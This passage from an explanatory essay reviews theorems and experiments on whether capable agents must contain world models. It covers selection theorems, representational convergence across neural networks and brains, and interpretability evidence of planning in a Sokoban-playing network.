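| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right arm |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right arm |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left arm |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left arm |

A perfect agent switches arms at *k* = 3, so an observer who knows nothing about the door can infer that it opens about three times in ten. The inference is less precise when the agent is less reliable. With a failure rate of 50%, the robot could switch at *k* = 2, 3 or 4, but it could not raise its left arm at *k* = 1, because its chance of success would be less than a fifth of the best available.

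The observer can repeat this for every state, action and result, and so recover the whole set of probabilities from the agent's choices. If *P* is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / [(*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)]).

For an event with a probability of 0.5, the limits are:

| Failure rate | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
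| 50% | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

An error bound of 0.71 is useless, since a probability estimate of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5. But goals with more steps can make up for a lower success rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate on goals with a thousand steps must have learned about as much as one that does nearly perfectly on goals with a hundred.

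The model can still miss rare events. At depth 101 with a failure rate of 10%, the limit on the model's error for an event with a probability of 0.01 is about 0.015. This is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the conditions.

### Agents that look one step ahead

An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need such a model. Richens and colleagues proved that even if it chooses perfectly for every such goal, its choices put no limit on the probabilities. Suppose it always picks the left lever when someone asks for food. The left lever might deliver food 90% of the time and the right one 80%, or the figures might be 2% and 1%. If the two levers work equally well, any choice is perfect, whatever the probabilities are.

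An agent like this still has to know which action is best for each result, much like a rat that passes the devaluation test. The theorem doesn't cover this looser kind of world model. The need to weigh one long course of action against another is what forces an agent to learn actual probabilities.

### A test of the method

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from a sample of 500 to 10,000 random steps. For goals of depth 100, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.156 for the agents with the least experience and 0.032 for those with the most. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions.

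For the least experienced agents, the error hardly fell as the goals got deeper. It was still 0.155 at depth 600, presumably because the procedure was accurately recovering the agents' mistaken beliefs.

But these agents were built to learn a model of the environment and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can extract a model from an agent designed to learn one. It is not evidence that a network without that design would develop a model.

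### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption, but its result is less precise. The failure rate must now be below 50%, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always gets at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing. For an event with a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 10% and depth 101, the limit on the error rises from 0.07 to 0.12.

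Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. The door goal above has many alternatives because the openings can come in any order. Suppose instead that the robot must choose between the door opening once and the door failing to open *s* times in a row. At 30% per push, one opening is less likely than three failures in a row (34%) but more likely than four (24%). So a perfect agent changes its choice at *s* = 4, and that switch alone is enough to place the probability between 0.28 and 0.32.

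Surprisingly, the theorem extends to environments that the agent can't fully see, even ones where every state looks the same and the agent never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof require little of the agent. They have no deadline, so the agent can move at random until it happens to have pushed the door ten times, and it might not notice when it has reached the goal. Only the first move takes thought, because the agent must know the door's probability and do some arithmetic.

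The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always saw the same thing could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the world. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

This point about the proof makes the theorem much less significant. The goals the proof relies on are more like quiz questions about the environment than tasks in it. An agent competent at *every* goal up to some depth must be able to answer them, so the theorem is valid. But an agent could be excellent at a wide range of ordinary tasks and poor at betting on how often a door will stick, and the theorem would not apply to it. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also be enough, but leave finding them to later work.

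### Average performance and memory

Real agents do well at some tasks and badly at others, so a guarantee that covers every goal is hard to meet. Nayebi requires only that average regret be low over a specified family of tasks. Each task again comes down to a bet. Suppose the better bet wins with probability ½ + *m* and the worse one with probability ½ − *m*. An agent that picks the worse bet with probability *w* has a regret of

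*δ* = 4*mw* / (1 + 2*m*).

If the better bet wins 80% of the time, *m* is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75*w*. An agent with an average regret of 3% on such bets therefore picks the worse bet 4% of the time. When the two bets are nearly equal, *m* is close to zero and mistakes add almost no regret, so good performance is not evidence that the agent can tell them apart.

Nayebi uses this to prove that an agent needs memory when it can't see everything. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, and the right bet wins 80% of the time in each. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories must bet the same way in both, so it wins only half the time on average, a regret of 37.5%. Any agent that does better must have a memory that differs between the two histories. Scrub jays returning to their trays of sand faced a similar problem, because the trays looked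 the same however old the worms were.

Nayebi concludes that good performance requires an agent to make only the distinctions that its tasks test. For example, if the bets are only about whether an event is more likely than not, an agent can perform perfectly without distinguishing a 51% chance from a 99% chance. To force it to learn the probability, the tasks must also make it choose between betting on the event and betting on lotteries with various odds.

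The paper also derives what Nayebi calls "informational modularity". If the tasks fall into blocks, the agent's memory must keep the distinctions that each block needs. This doesn't show that the agent has the separate parts with narrow connections that Wentworth wanted, because a single memory that mixes all the distinctions together could also satisfy the result.

### The Good Regulator theorem

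These results improve on a theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". People often cite it as proof that anything that controls its surroundings must contain a model of them.

According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby's theorem establishes something much weaker. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to a given state in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed set of responses as a model, but the response can be the same in every state. Suppose a machine has a reset button that always returns it to the same condition. A device that presses the button at every step controls the machine perfectly, and it counts as a model of the machine even though it contains no information about the machine.

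The newer theorems exclude such trivial cases through their choice of tasks. A robot that always raises its left arm will fail badly when *k* is small. Nayebi requires each of the two possible bets to be clearly right reasonably often, which rules out always betting the same way. The reset device would fail if asked to put the machine into any other condition.

### Does selection favor accurate perception?

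Researchers who study perception have had a similar dispute about evolution. Donald Hoffman and several colleagues believe that natural selection keeps animals from perceiving the world as it is. In their *interface theory*, perception is like a computer's desktop, whose icons are useful but look nothing like the circuits behind them.

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues defended this view with a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2017; journal version 2021). They compared two strategies. An animal using the "Truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each sensation, then chooses the sensation whose state is best for it. An animal using the "Fitness-only" strategy chooses the sensation with the highest average payoff across all the possible states.

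In their example, three foods are worth 20, 4 and 3, and the food worth 20 is rare. The animals choose between two sensations. The first most probably comes from the food worth 4 and the second from the food worth 3, so the Truth animal prefers the first. But the second comes from the food worth 20 a fifth of the time, so its average payoff is 6.6, compared with 5 for the first. Fitness-only chooses the second and wins.

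The theorem generalizes this to randomly chosen payoffs. With |*X*| possible sensations, the chance that Fitness-only strictly beats Truth is at least

(|*X*| − 3) / (|*X*| − 1),

or about 98% with 100 sensations. The step in the 2017 proof that produces this number looks faulty. To find how often the two strategies pick the same sensation, it divides the number of sensations by the number of pairs of *different* sensations, which for two sensations gives a probability of 2. It also ignores the fact that a sensation whose likeliest cause is good for the animal will tend to have a high average payoff too.

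The safer part of the theorem, that Fitness-only never has a lower average payoff, is true by definition, because Fitness-only picks the highest average. The Truth animal loses because it ignores its uncertainty and acts on a single best guess. The Fitness-only calculation uses the probabilities of all the states, which is more information about the world than the Truth animal acts on. An animal might store only the resulting averages, but then it would have to relearn them whenever its needs changed.

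Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) take up this last problem in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. They imagine a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty water. A frog that saw pools only as "good" or "bad" would choose well where to lay its eggs, though very fresh and very salty pools could look the same to it. But if the frog also eats larvae that are most nutritious in fresh water, it needs to tell fresh pools from salty ones, and seeing pools in the way that suited egg-laying makes it harder to find the best food.

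To test this idea, they simulated the evolution of agents that saw 11 amounts of a resource as two colors. Perception counted as accurate if all the amounts seen as one color were smaller than all those seen as the other. Each agent made 100 choices per generation, and those that earned more left more copies of themselves. Accurate perception became the most common kind in 8% of the runs with one task, 12% with five, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

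Berke and colleagues state that their result depends on an agent's colors staying the same across tasks. If perception could change with the goal, a separate misleading view for each task would work just as well. They argue that human perception is inflexible, since recognizing an illusion doesn't make it go away, but they acknowledge that this claim is controversial. Their payoffs also varied smoothly, so similar amounts usually earned similar rewards. If payoffs had been assigned to amounts at random, grouping similar amounts would presumably have brought no advantage.

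Within those limits, the simulations agree with the theorems about goals. An animal with one task can do well with a picture of the world that suits only that task, and *Venturia* wasps may have such a picture. Many different tasks favor a single accurate picture if they all have to share it.

### A model that an outsider can extract

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can compute a world model from the agent's choices. Their theorem doesn't require the agent to have a single picture of the world shared across its goals, and they say explicitly that it doesn't show that the agent uses the world model to plan.

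An agent that looks up its first move in a table and then wanders at random shows how large this gap can be. The test environment has 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 attempts per goal, the either-or goals in the proof call for about 100,000 first moves, which would fit in 13 kilobytes at one bit each. By Cifuentes's argument, an agent with this table is perfect at all these goals, and an observer could extract an accurate world model from it. But the agent predicts nothing, and it would be hopeless at any goal that wasn't in the table.

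An agent competent at *all* goals could not store its answers in a table, because this environment has on the order of 2²⁰⁰⁰ goals even among those with only two alternatives and a depth of 10. It would have to work out its actions as it went along, and the obvious way to do so is to store the 2,000 probabilities and calculate from them. This is a reasonable argument for both a world model and some kind of planning. However, it relies on the agent's limited size, which is not part of the theorem, and an agent that doesn't use a table isn't necessarily a planner.

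The theorem also gives no support to the idea that training produces systems with goals of their own, meaning lasting goals that they pursue when nobody has asked them to. Its agents receive their goals from outside, and changing the goal changes what they do. The proof therefore assumes a represented goal and derives only the model. Similarly, a navigation app can contain a good map and find a route to any address without having a destination of its own.

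The argument from optimality covers a wide range of situations, while the theorem covers a wide range of goals in one unchanging environment. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned a model of what causes what. This takes more knowledge than planning in an unchanging environment, where an agent can plan well if it knows only that low barometer readings and rain go together. If someone might start setting the barometer by hand, the agent also needs to know whether the readings cause the rain.

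Richens and colleagues go too far in suggesting that their theorem could also explain how abilities such as imagination arose in animals. Biologists have proposed special causes for these abilities, such as the demands of social life. Richens and colleagues reason that an animal that has to get simple either-or choices right the first time, perhaps because a mistake would kill it, would need a world model anyway, and that this model could support many other abilities. But natural selection depends on how an animal handles the choices it actually meets, and the wasps show how well a few fixed rules can handle those. The theorem applies only if the range of goals is already wide, so it can't explain why some lineages came to have such a range and most did not. An animal with a world model also can't use it to imagine anything until it has some way to run the model.

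Developers train instruction-following AI systems to pursue a wide range of goals, so the theorem fits these systems better than it fits wasps. It still gives no guarantee about a system that follows most instructions well but fails at long or unusual ones.

### Whether two capable agents would be alike

One of Nayebi's results bears directly on convergence. If two agents with different designs both reach almost zero regret on the same family of tasks, and neither agent's memory makes distinctions the tasks don't require, then the two memories must divide up the possible histories in exactly the same way. Each state of one memory corresponds to a state of the other, even if the agents encode them differently.

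This would be a selection theorem for convergence itself, with no common ancestor or shared design to explain the similarity. But the result depends heavily on the second condition, because an agent that remembers more than it needs can perform just as well, and its extra distinctions need not match another agent's. The proof doesn't show that training removes them. The translation also concerns only which histories the memories separate, so two agents could meet the conditions and still store and process the information in very different ways. Researchers have to compare the internals of trained systems to find out how similar they are.

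## Similar representations in separately trained networks

Researchers have compared hundreds of trained networks with one another and with human brains. Many think the networks are converging, and some call this convergent evolution. They mostly compare *representations*. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that the input produces in one of the network's layers.

Researchers compare such lists across two networks by giving both networks the same items and checking whether items that are close together in one are also close together in the other. Comparing the lists number by number would make no sense, because the twelfth number in one network has no special connection to the twelfth in the other, and the lists may have different lengths.

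### Two measures and four words

Suppose three tiny networks each represent four words with a single number:

| Network | Dog | Wolf | Car | Truck | Global similarity to A | Nearest neighbors shared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | | |
| B | 2 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 0.52 | 100% |
| C | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.97 | 50% |

The global measure here is *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which uses the distances between all the items and runs from 0 to 1. When each network gives each item one number, CKA is the squared correlation between two rows of the table. *Neighbor overlap* ignores distances and counts how often an item's nearest neighbor is the same in both networks.

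Network B pairs the animals and the vehicles as A does but reverses the order within each pair, which lowers the global score. Network C has almost the same layout as A, but its wolf is slightly closer to the car than to the dog. So B is more like A when we compare nearest neighbors, but C is more like A by the global score. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that we can't assess a claim of convergence until we specify what counts as the same representation, and that the answer may also depend on the inputs.

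### Plato's cave and a null model

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks converge on the same statistical model of the world as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Huh's group thought of images and text as different shadows of one world. They gave 1,024 images to vision networks and the matching captions to language models. When two images had neighboring representations in a vision network, their captions were more often neighbors in the more capable language models.

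But how similar would two unrelated networks look? To find out, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffled the captions so that each image had a random partner, and then recalculated the similarity many times. This null model does the job that the cow did in the search for echolocation genes. If *τ* is a score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

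(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*),

where *s* is the score with the true pairing. Anything below *τ* counts as zero.

With *n* items and *k* neighbors each, the neighbor overlap between two unrelated networks is *k*/(*n* − 1) on average. This chance overlap is a third in the example with four words and about 1% with 1,024 items and ten neighbors. It doesn't depend on the size of the networks.

CKA's chance level, by contrast, rises with a network's width, the length of its lists. A network with at least three numbers per word could place all four words equally far from each other. If two networks did this, their CKA would be 1 regardless of how the words were paired. Wide networks tested on few items can therefore look alike by chance. In the comparisons of images with captions, each list had up to eight times as many numbers as there were items.

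Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 40-layer networks give 1,600, so the best match tends to be higher in deeper networks even if all the matches are noise. Gröger and colleagues dealt with this by also recording the best match in each shuffle.

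Before calibration, CKA between vision and language networks had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart they are, and called this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*.

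### What converges, if anything

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that this comparison had changed two things at once, since CKA is global and depends on distances, while neighbor overlap is local and ignores them. The paper therefore added a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, the measure finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items, then counts how many links two networks share. This overlap also rose with capability after calibration.

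They then gave a shared link full credit only if it had the same relative length in both networks. In one setting, a 20% difference in length cut a link's credit to 16%. Neighbor overlap then fell to 39% of its original value and the global measure to 35%. With stricter settings, the upward trend also flattened. This suggests that the networks' representations match much more closely in which items are related than in how far apart those items are.

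*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replied to both groups in October. It pointed out that the shortest set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. In the example, networks A and B share two of their three links, dog to wolf and car to truck, and both are nearest-neighbor links. Among real pairs of vision and language networks, about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbor links, so the new global measure mostly repeats the local one.

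Their more serious objection is that when researchers calibrate a best match, the threshold tends to depend on the pair of layers with the highest chance similarity, which may not be the pair that matches best. Suppose two small networks have a best match of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and two large ones have 0.60 and 0.40. The calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.33, so calibration has turned an increase with size into a decrease. This happened in one family of language models, where the correlation between CKA and size went from 0.68 to −0.85, though the family had only three sizes. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

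They also tested the effect of trimming extreme values from the data, which Huh's group had done before comparing networks. Without trimming, the trends at the middle layer of one family reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbor overlap. A trend that depends this much on a routine preprocessing choice is weak support for either hypothesis.

The similarity is also modest. With 256 images, a typical vision network and language model shared 9.1% of their ten nearest neighbors, compared with 3.9% expected by chance. With 16,384 images, they shared 0.85%, compared with 0.06% expected by chance. That is 14 times the chance level, so the similarity is real, but more than 99% of the nearest neighbors differ. The networks seem to form similar broad groups of images but differ in which particular images they place closest together.

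### Whether networks use their representations alike

Two networks can have similar representations but use them differently. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested more directly whether networks use their representations in the same way. For each word, they calculated which change to a layer's activity would most increase a model's tendency to produce that word. They compared how these changes were arranged in 23 language models from five families, using a version of the similarity measure CKA that scores zero at chance. In late layers the average score was 0.78, and shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. The final step, where each model scores possible words, gives 0.64 on its own, so much of the similarity is already present there.

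The researchers also used 1,446 words to find a rotation that aligns the representations of a text-only language model with those of a model that accepts images. They then took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in the text model, rotated it, and added it to the second model's representation of a photograph of a dog. The second model answered that the picture showed an elephant, although neither word was among the 1,446. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because changing the model's internal state changed its behavior.

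Other work suggests that the similarity is weaker when models have to reason. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave language models 800 problems in mathematics, science and common sense. They split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. A classifier trained on one model predicted whether another would answer correctly with 66% accuracy, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the information the classifier relied on changed at most 5.5% of the answers.

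They used ordinary CKA on a few hundred items at a time, in models with thousands of dimensions, so chance probably inflates many of their scores. Chance is less likely to explain the large drop in scores between early and late layers, because a model has the same width throughout.

For most subjects, models were more alike on problems they failed than on problems they solved. The reverse was true in mathematics, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways.

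### Hard tasks and few solutions

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins had stated this idea as a general principle in 2024. According to their *contravariance principle*, the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so any two systems that succeed at a hard task are likely to be similar inside. For example, there are presumably far fewer ways to recognize a thousand kinds of object in photographs than to tell black squares from white ones.

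*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns part of the principle into theorems. It distinguishes two kinds of match between layers. In a weak match, a linear formula converts one network's activity into the other's, perhaps by mixing many units. In a strong match, individual units correspond one to one.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which a weak match implies a strong one. A common type of unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so a graph of its output has a kink at zero. A linear formula can stretch and mix signals, but it can't remove a kink or create one somewhere else. If two networks match weakly both before and after a layer of such units, their kinks must be in the same places, so the units themselves match. This holds only for units that the task uses. If a layer has *d* units and no solution to the task can use fewer than *m*,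 at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the layer's units must match. In a layer of 400 units, at least 75% must match if the task needs 300 of them, but the guaranteed minimum is only 5% if it needs 20.

Another theorem starts from a weak match between two networks at the last layer alone. If no layer contains redundant units, the match spreads backward one layer at a time, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights. This goes beyond Nayebi's earlier result about minimal memories because it limits how complicated the translation between the two networks can be. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable".

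That conclusion depends on unconfirmed assumptions. The theorems assume that networks have little redundancy and that tasks use most of the units. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large models probably do use much of their width, because they keep improving as they get larger, but they leave measuring this to later work. They also leave open whether learning steers networks toward the exceptional weights. For brains, it is also hard to decide what would count as the last layer.

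Networks with redundancy can behave alike but differ internally. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes 20 pairs of networks with different early training and the same later training. In 16 pairs, the two networks soon matched in accuracy, but their representations still reflected their early training, and they disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions. Accuracy was about 98.5%, so the task may have been too easy for contravariance to apply.

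Shi and colleagues found an even clearer case in a very simple network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. Under plain gradient descent, two runs kept differences that came from their random starting weights. None of the 48 pairs matched on neighbors or distances, regardless of the amount of data. When training also included a small penalty on large weights, runs with at least 4,096 examples matched reliably. The task alone did not determine the network's internal arrangement, but adding the penalty did. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that the energy that neurons use has a similar effect in brains.

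### Overlapping constraints

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, attribute the similarity to shared constraints rather than a universal endpoint. An animal's *Umwelt* is the part of the world that it can sense and act on and that matters to it. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, but it can't see red. Bosch and colleagues think that an animal's representations are a compromise between its senses, body, goals, energy supply and surroundings, and that architecture, training data and objective play the same role for an artificial network. On this view, two systems have similar representations to the extent that their constraints overlap.

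On the Platonic view, differences between capable systems should be errors that shrink as the systems improve, whereas on the Umwelt view many of them are useful and should persist. Bosch and colleagues list systematic differences between species, between people and between networks. For example, typical vision networks identify objects largely by texture, while people rely more on shape.

A defender of the Platonic hypothesis could answer that bees and current networks lack the capacity or the data to converge. Bosch and colleagues doubt that a bee with a bigger brain would represent the world as people do, but they accept that the question is theoretical. This defense makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since its defenders can attribute any remaining difference to the systems not being capable enough yet.

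Contravariance fits the Umwelt hypothesis better than it may seem to, because the theorems are about networks that solve the same hard task, which is a constraint they share. Yamins and Nayebi expect much less similarity between networks trained on different tasks. Kulveit and Hadshar's account of basins also allows for several endpoints, as with camera eyes and compound eyes.

### Brains and networks

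The best-known comparisons between networks and brains are about vision. Networks trained to recognize objects can predict the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, and earlier layers tend to match earlier stages of visual processing. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the extent of the correspondence as still controversial.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, call the similarity between brains and AI models convergent evolution and compare it to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses. They took brain scans of people looking at photographs, gave the photographs to 594 vision networks and their captions to 36 language models, and used CKA to measure how similar the networks were to regions of the brain. Models that scored higher on standard tests were more brain-like, with a correlation of 0.89 for language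 models and 0.53 for vision networks. During training, similarity to the brain rose before performance did. The researchers suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step toward greater ability.

The correlation for language models is high, but better language models also tend to be larger and wider, and width raises CKA even between unrelated representations. Without a calibration like the one Gröger and colleagues used, size could explain part of the result. The timing also doesn't show that the representations are necessary, because something can appear early in training without causing what comes later.

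Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, set out the main rival explanation, that networks and brains may be alike just because both receive natural images, both have to recognize objects, and the networks' architecture suits the task. Dittrich and Kinne believe the deeper cause is that compact descriptions of the world are useful only if they still hold when conditions change. They propose to keep the data and architecture fixed, vary how conditions change during training, and measure whether the network becomes more brain-like. This experiment would be much more informative than another correlation across existing models.

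### Shared data as a kind of ancestry

Some trained networks descend from the same earlier network. The language models in the brain study, for example, include both Llama 3.1 and a version of it that other developers had trained further. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies with the data in different orders. When they copied one image network after 3% of its training, or a larger one after 20%, even a network built by blending the copies' final weights worked well. The similarity between the copies is homology because they inherited their solution from the network they were copied from.

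Similarity that comes from a shared architecture is more like an inherited body plan than convergent evolution. Usama and Chang found a higher CKA between networks with random weights (0.864) than between trained networks (0.612). Width may inflate both figures, but the comparison shows that a high score is not evidence that the networks learned the same thing. Yamins and Nayebi note that untrained networks can also predict brain responses well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones.

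The studies of images and captions report 204 pairs of networks, but these amount to fewer than 204 independent trials because they come from 12 language models and 17 vision networks. The language models belong to three families, one of which is an open reproduction of another. Some of the vision networks were trained on images with captions, so they had also learned from text.

Shared data is the most difficult case. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) states that today's large models cannot have completely independent training data, and that separating the effect of shared data from that of a shared world is an open problem. Sharing a dataset is not quite the same as sharing an ancestor, because networks that start from different random weights each have to develop their own structure rather than inherit it. They are separate trials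 of what training on *that data* produces but, like the sticklebacks in their lakes, weak evidence about training in general.

Text also differs from sunlight and water in that it was written by people, who already divide the world into dogs, wolves, cars and trucks. A language model that learns these categories may be copying them from people, in which case its resemblance to a human brain is partly inherited.

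The best evidence against this explanation comes from Murphy and Brostow. They also tested 19 image classifiers that had never been trained on text. Again, a single rotation mapped representations of words from a language model to the classifiers and back, including words not used to find the rotation. Shared text can't explain this result, but people had chosen the thousand categories and labeled the training images, so human concepts were still part of the training.

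### From shared representations to goals and search

Even without these doubts, if every capable network represented objects in the same way, that would support only a limited claim about world models. A system has to distinguish dogs from trucks before it can predict what either will do, but shared representations would not show that the networks predict anything. Neighbor overlap and CKA compare how networks arrange a set of inputs, and neither tests whether a network can predict the results of an action.

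The measures provide even less evidence about goals. A delivery driver and a burglar may have identical maps of a town but look for different houses, and a printed copy of the map has no goal. Similarly, two networks could have identical representations of houses and streets even if only one contained a planner that used them.

Moving the representation of "elephant" from one model to another changed the second model's behavior, which is part of the test for a represented goal. But it changed how that model described its input, not an outcome the model was working toward.

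Image classifiers share a good deal of structure with language models, but they only name what is in a picture and have no sequence of actions to plan. This shared structure can therefore exist in a system without goals or search.

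## World models, planning and goals found inside trained networks

To find out whether a network plans, researchers have to look for a plan inside it and see what happens when they change that plan. They have done this most thoroughly with a small network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game.

### A network that plans box pushes

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid and onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard research version has four boxes on an 8-by-8 grid.

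In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play this game without giving it the rules or a search procedure, which a programmer could use to build a planner. They used *model-free reinforcement learning*, which makes rewarded actions more likely and doesn't train the network to predict what the board will look like next. Networks of this kind beat MuZero, a program with an explicit model and search, and they solve more levels if they get extra time before the first move. That looks like planning, but a large stock of learned habits might produce the same behavior.

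*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined one such network after 250 million moves of training. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. Some probes used the numbers for one square to predict whether a box would later leave that square going up, down, left or right, or never leave it again. Others predicted the player's own steps. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When drawn on the board, their predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

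A probe shows only a correlation, so Bush and colleagues also used the probes' weights to rewrite the plan. Suppose a square had just two numbers, (1, 2), and the weights were (−1, 1) for "right" and (2, −1) for "never". "Right" scores 1 and "never" scores 0, so the probe reads "right". Adding the weights for "never" to the square's numbers gives (3, 1). "Right" now scores −2 and "never" scores 5, so the probe reads "never".

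The researchers made 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally took the short route. They edited its activations to represent "never" on the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one, then counted how often the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made random changes of similar size to the activations.

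| Layer changed | Player's route: plan rewritten | Player's route: random change | Box's route: plan rewritten | Box's route: random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Random changes sent the player the long way surprisingly often, so the box results in the third layer are the most convincing.

The network updates its internal numbers three times per move. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five moves, the probes' predictions of its later behavior improved over the 15 extra updates, as expected if the network was refining a plan. In some examples, it planned an obvious route, found it blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. It extended routes forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time. Among copies saved early in training, only those with plans clear enough for the probes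 to read benefited from extra time.

Most of the evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes from such examples. In 2025, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues also studied the weights of a similar network and found that connections between neighboring squares encode how each push moves a box. Where a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps. So the network has a rule for what a push does and applies it to pushes it hasn't made. Nobody has shown that the ant's path integrator does anything like this.

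Interventions therefore confirm that the Sokoban network has a planning process, and it has at least part of a world model. It is harder to show that the network represents a goal. Because the boxes always belong on the targets, the network may have only a fixed tendency to grow routes from targets, with no internal state for the goal that anyone could change. The network's design also helped it plan, because its internal grid matches the board and its repeated updates suit spreading routes across it. Bush and colleagues also found planning in a version of Pac-Man and in another type of network, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

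### Accurate predictions without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a network that only had to predict, unlike the Sokoban network, which had to act. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its forecasts of the next positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

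Johannes Kepler could also forecast orbits, from geometric patterns, decades before Isaac Newton explained them with a force:

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*².

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and *r* is the distance between them. To test whether the network had gone beyond Kepler, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that already worked with masses, distances and velocities should learn this easily, but its answers were poor. The researchers then used a program to search for the formula that best fit those answers. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different laws of gravity, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five left out distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

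The comparison is a little unfair. A light planet and a heavy one follow nearly the same orbit, so positions reveal little about a planet's mass, which the force depends on. But the network had the positions of the planet and its sun, and most of its formulas left out the distance between them.

The experiment also tests what the network learns from extra training, not what it already contains, so it can't rule out a good model that the extra training failed to use. And the network had no actions to choose. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, including models that passively forecast observations and models that predict the effects of actions. Forecasting an undisturbed orbit doesn't require knowing what would happen if something pushed the planet.

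### The Othello network

The best-known early case of a world model learned from prediction involved the game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from random legal games, without ever showing it a board. Probes could still recover the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When the researchers altered this internal board, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it used the representation to make its predictions. Predicting the moves did not require representing a goal, because they had been chosen at random rather than to win.

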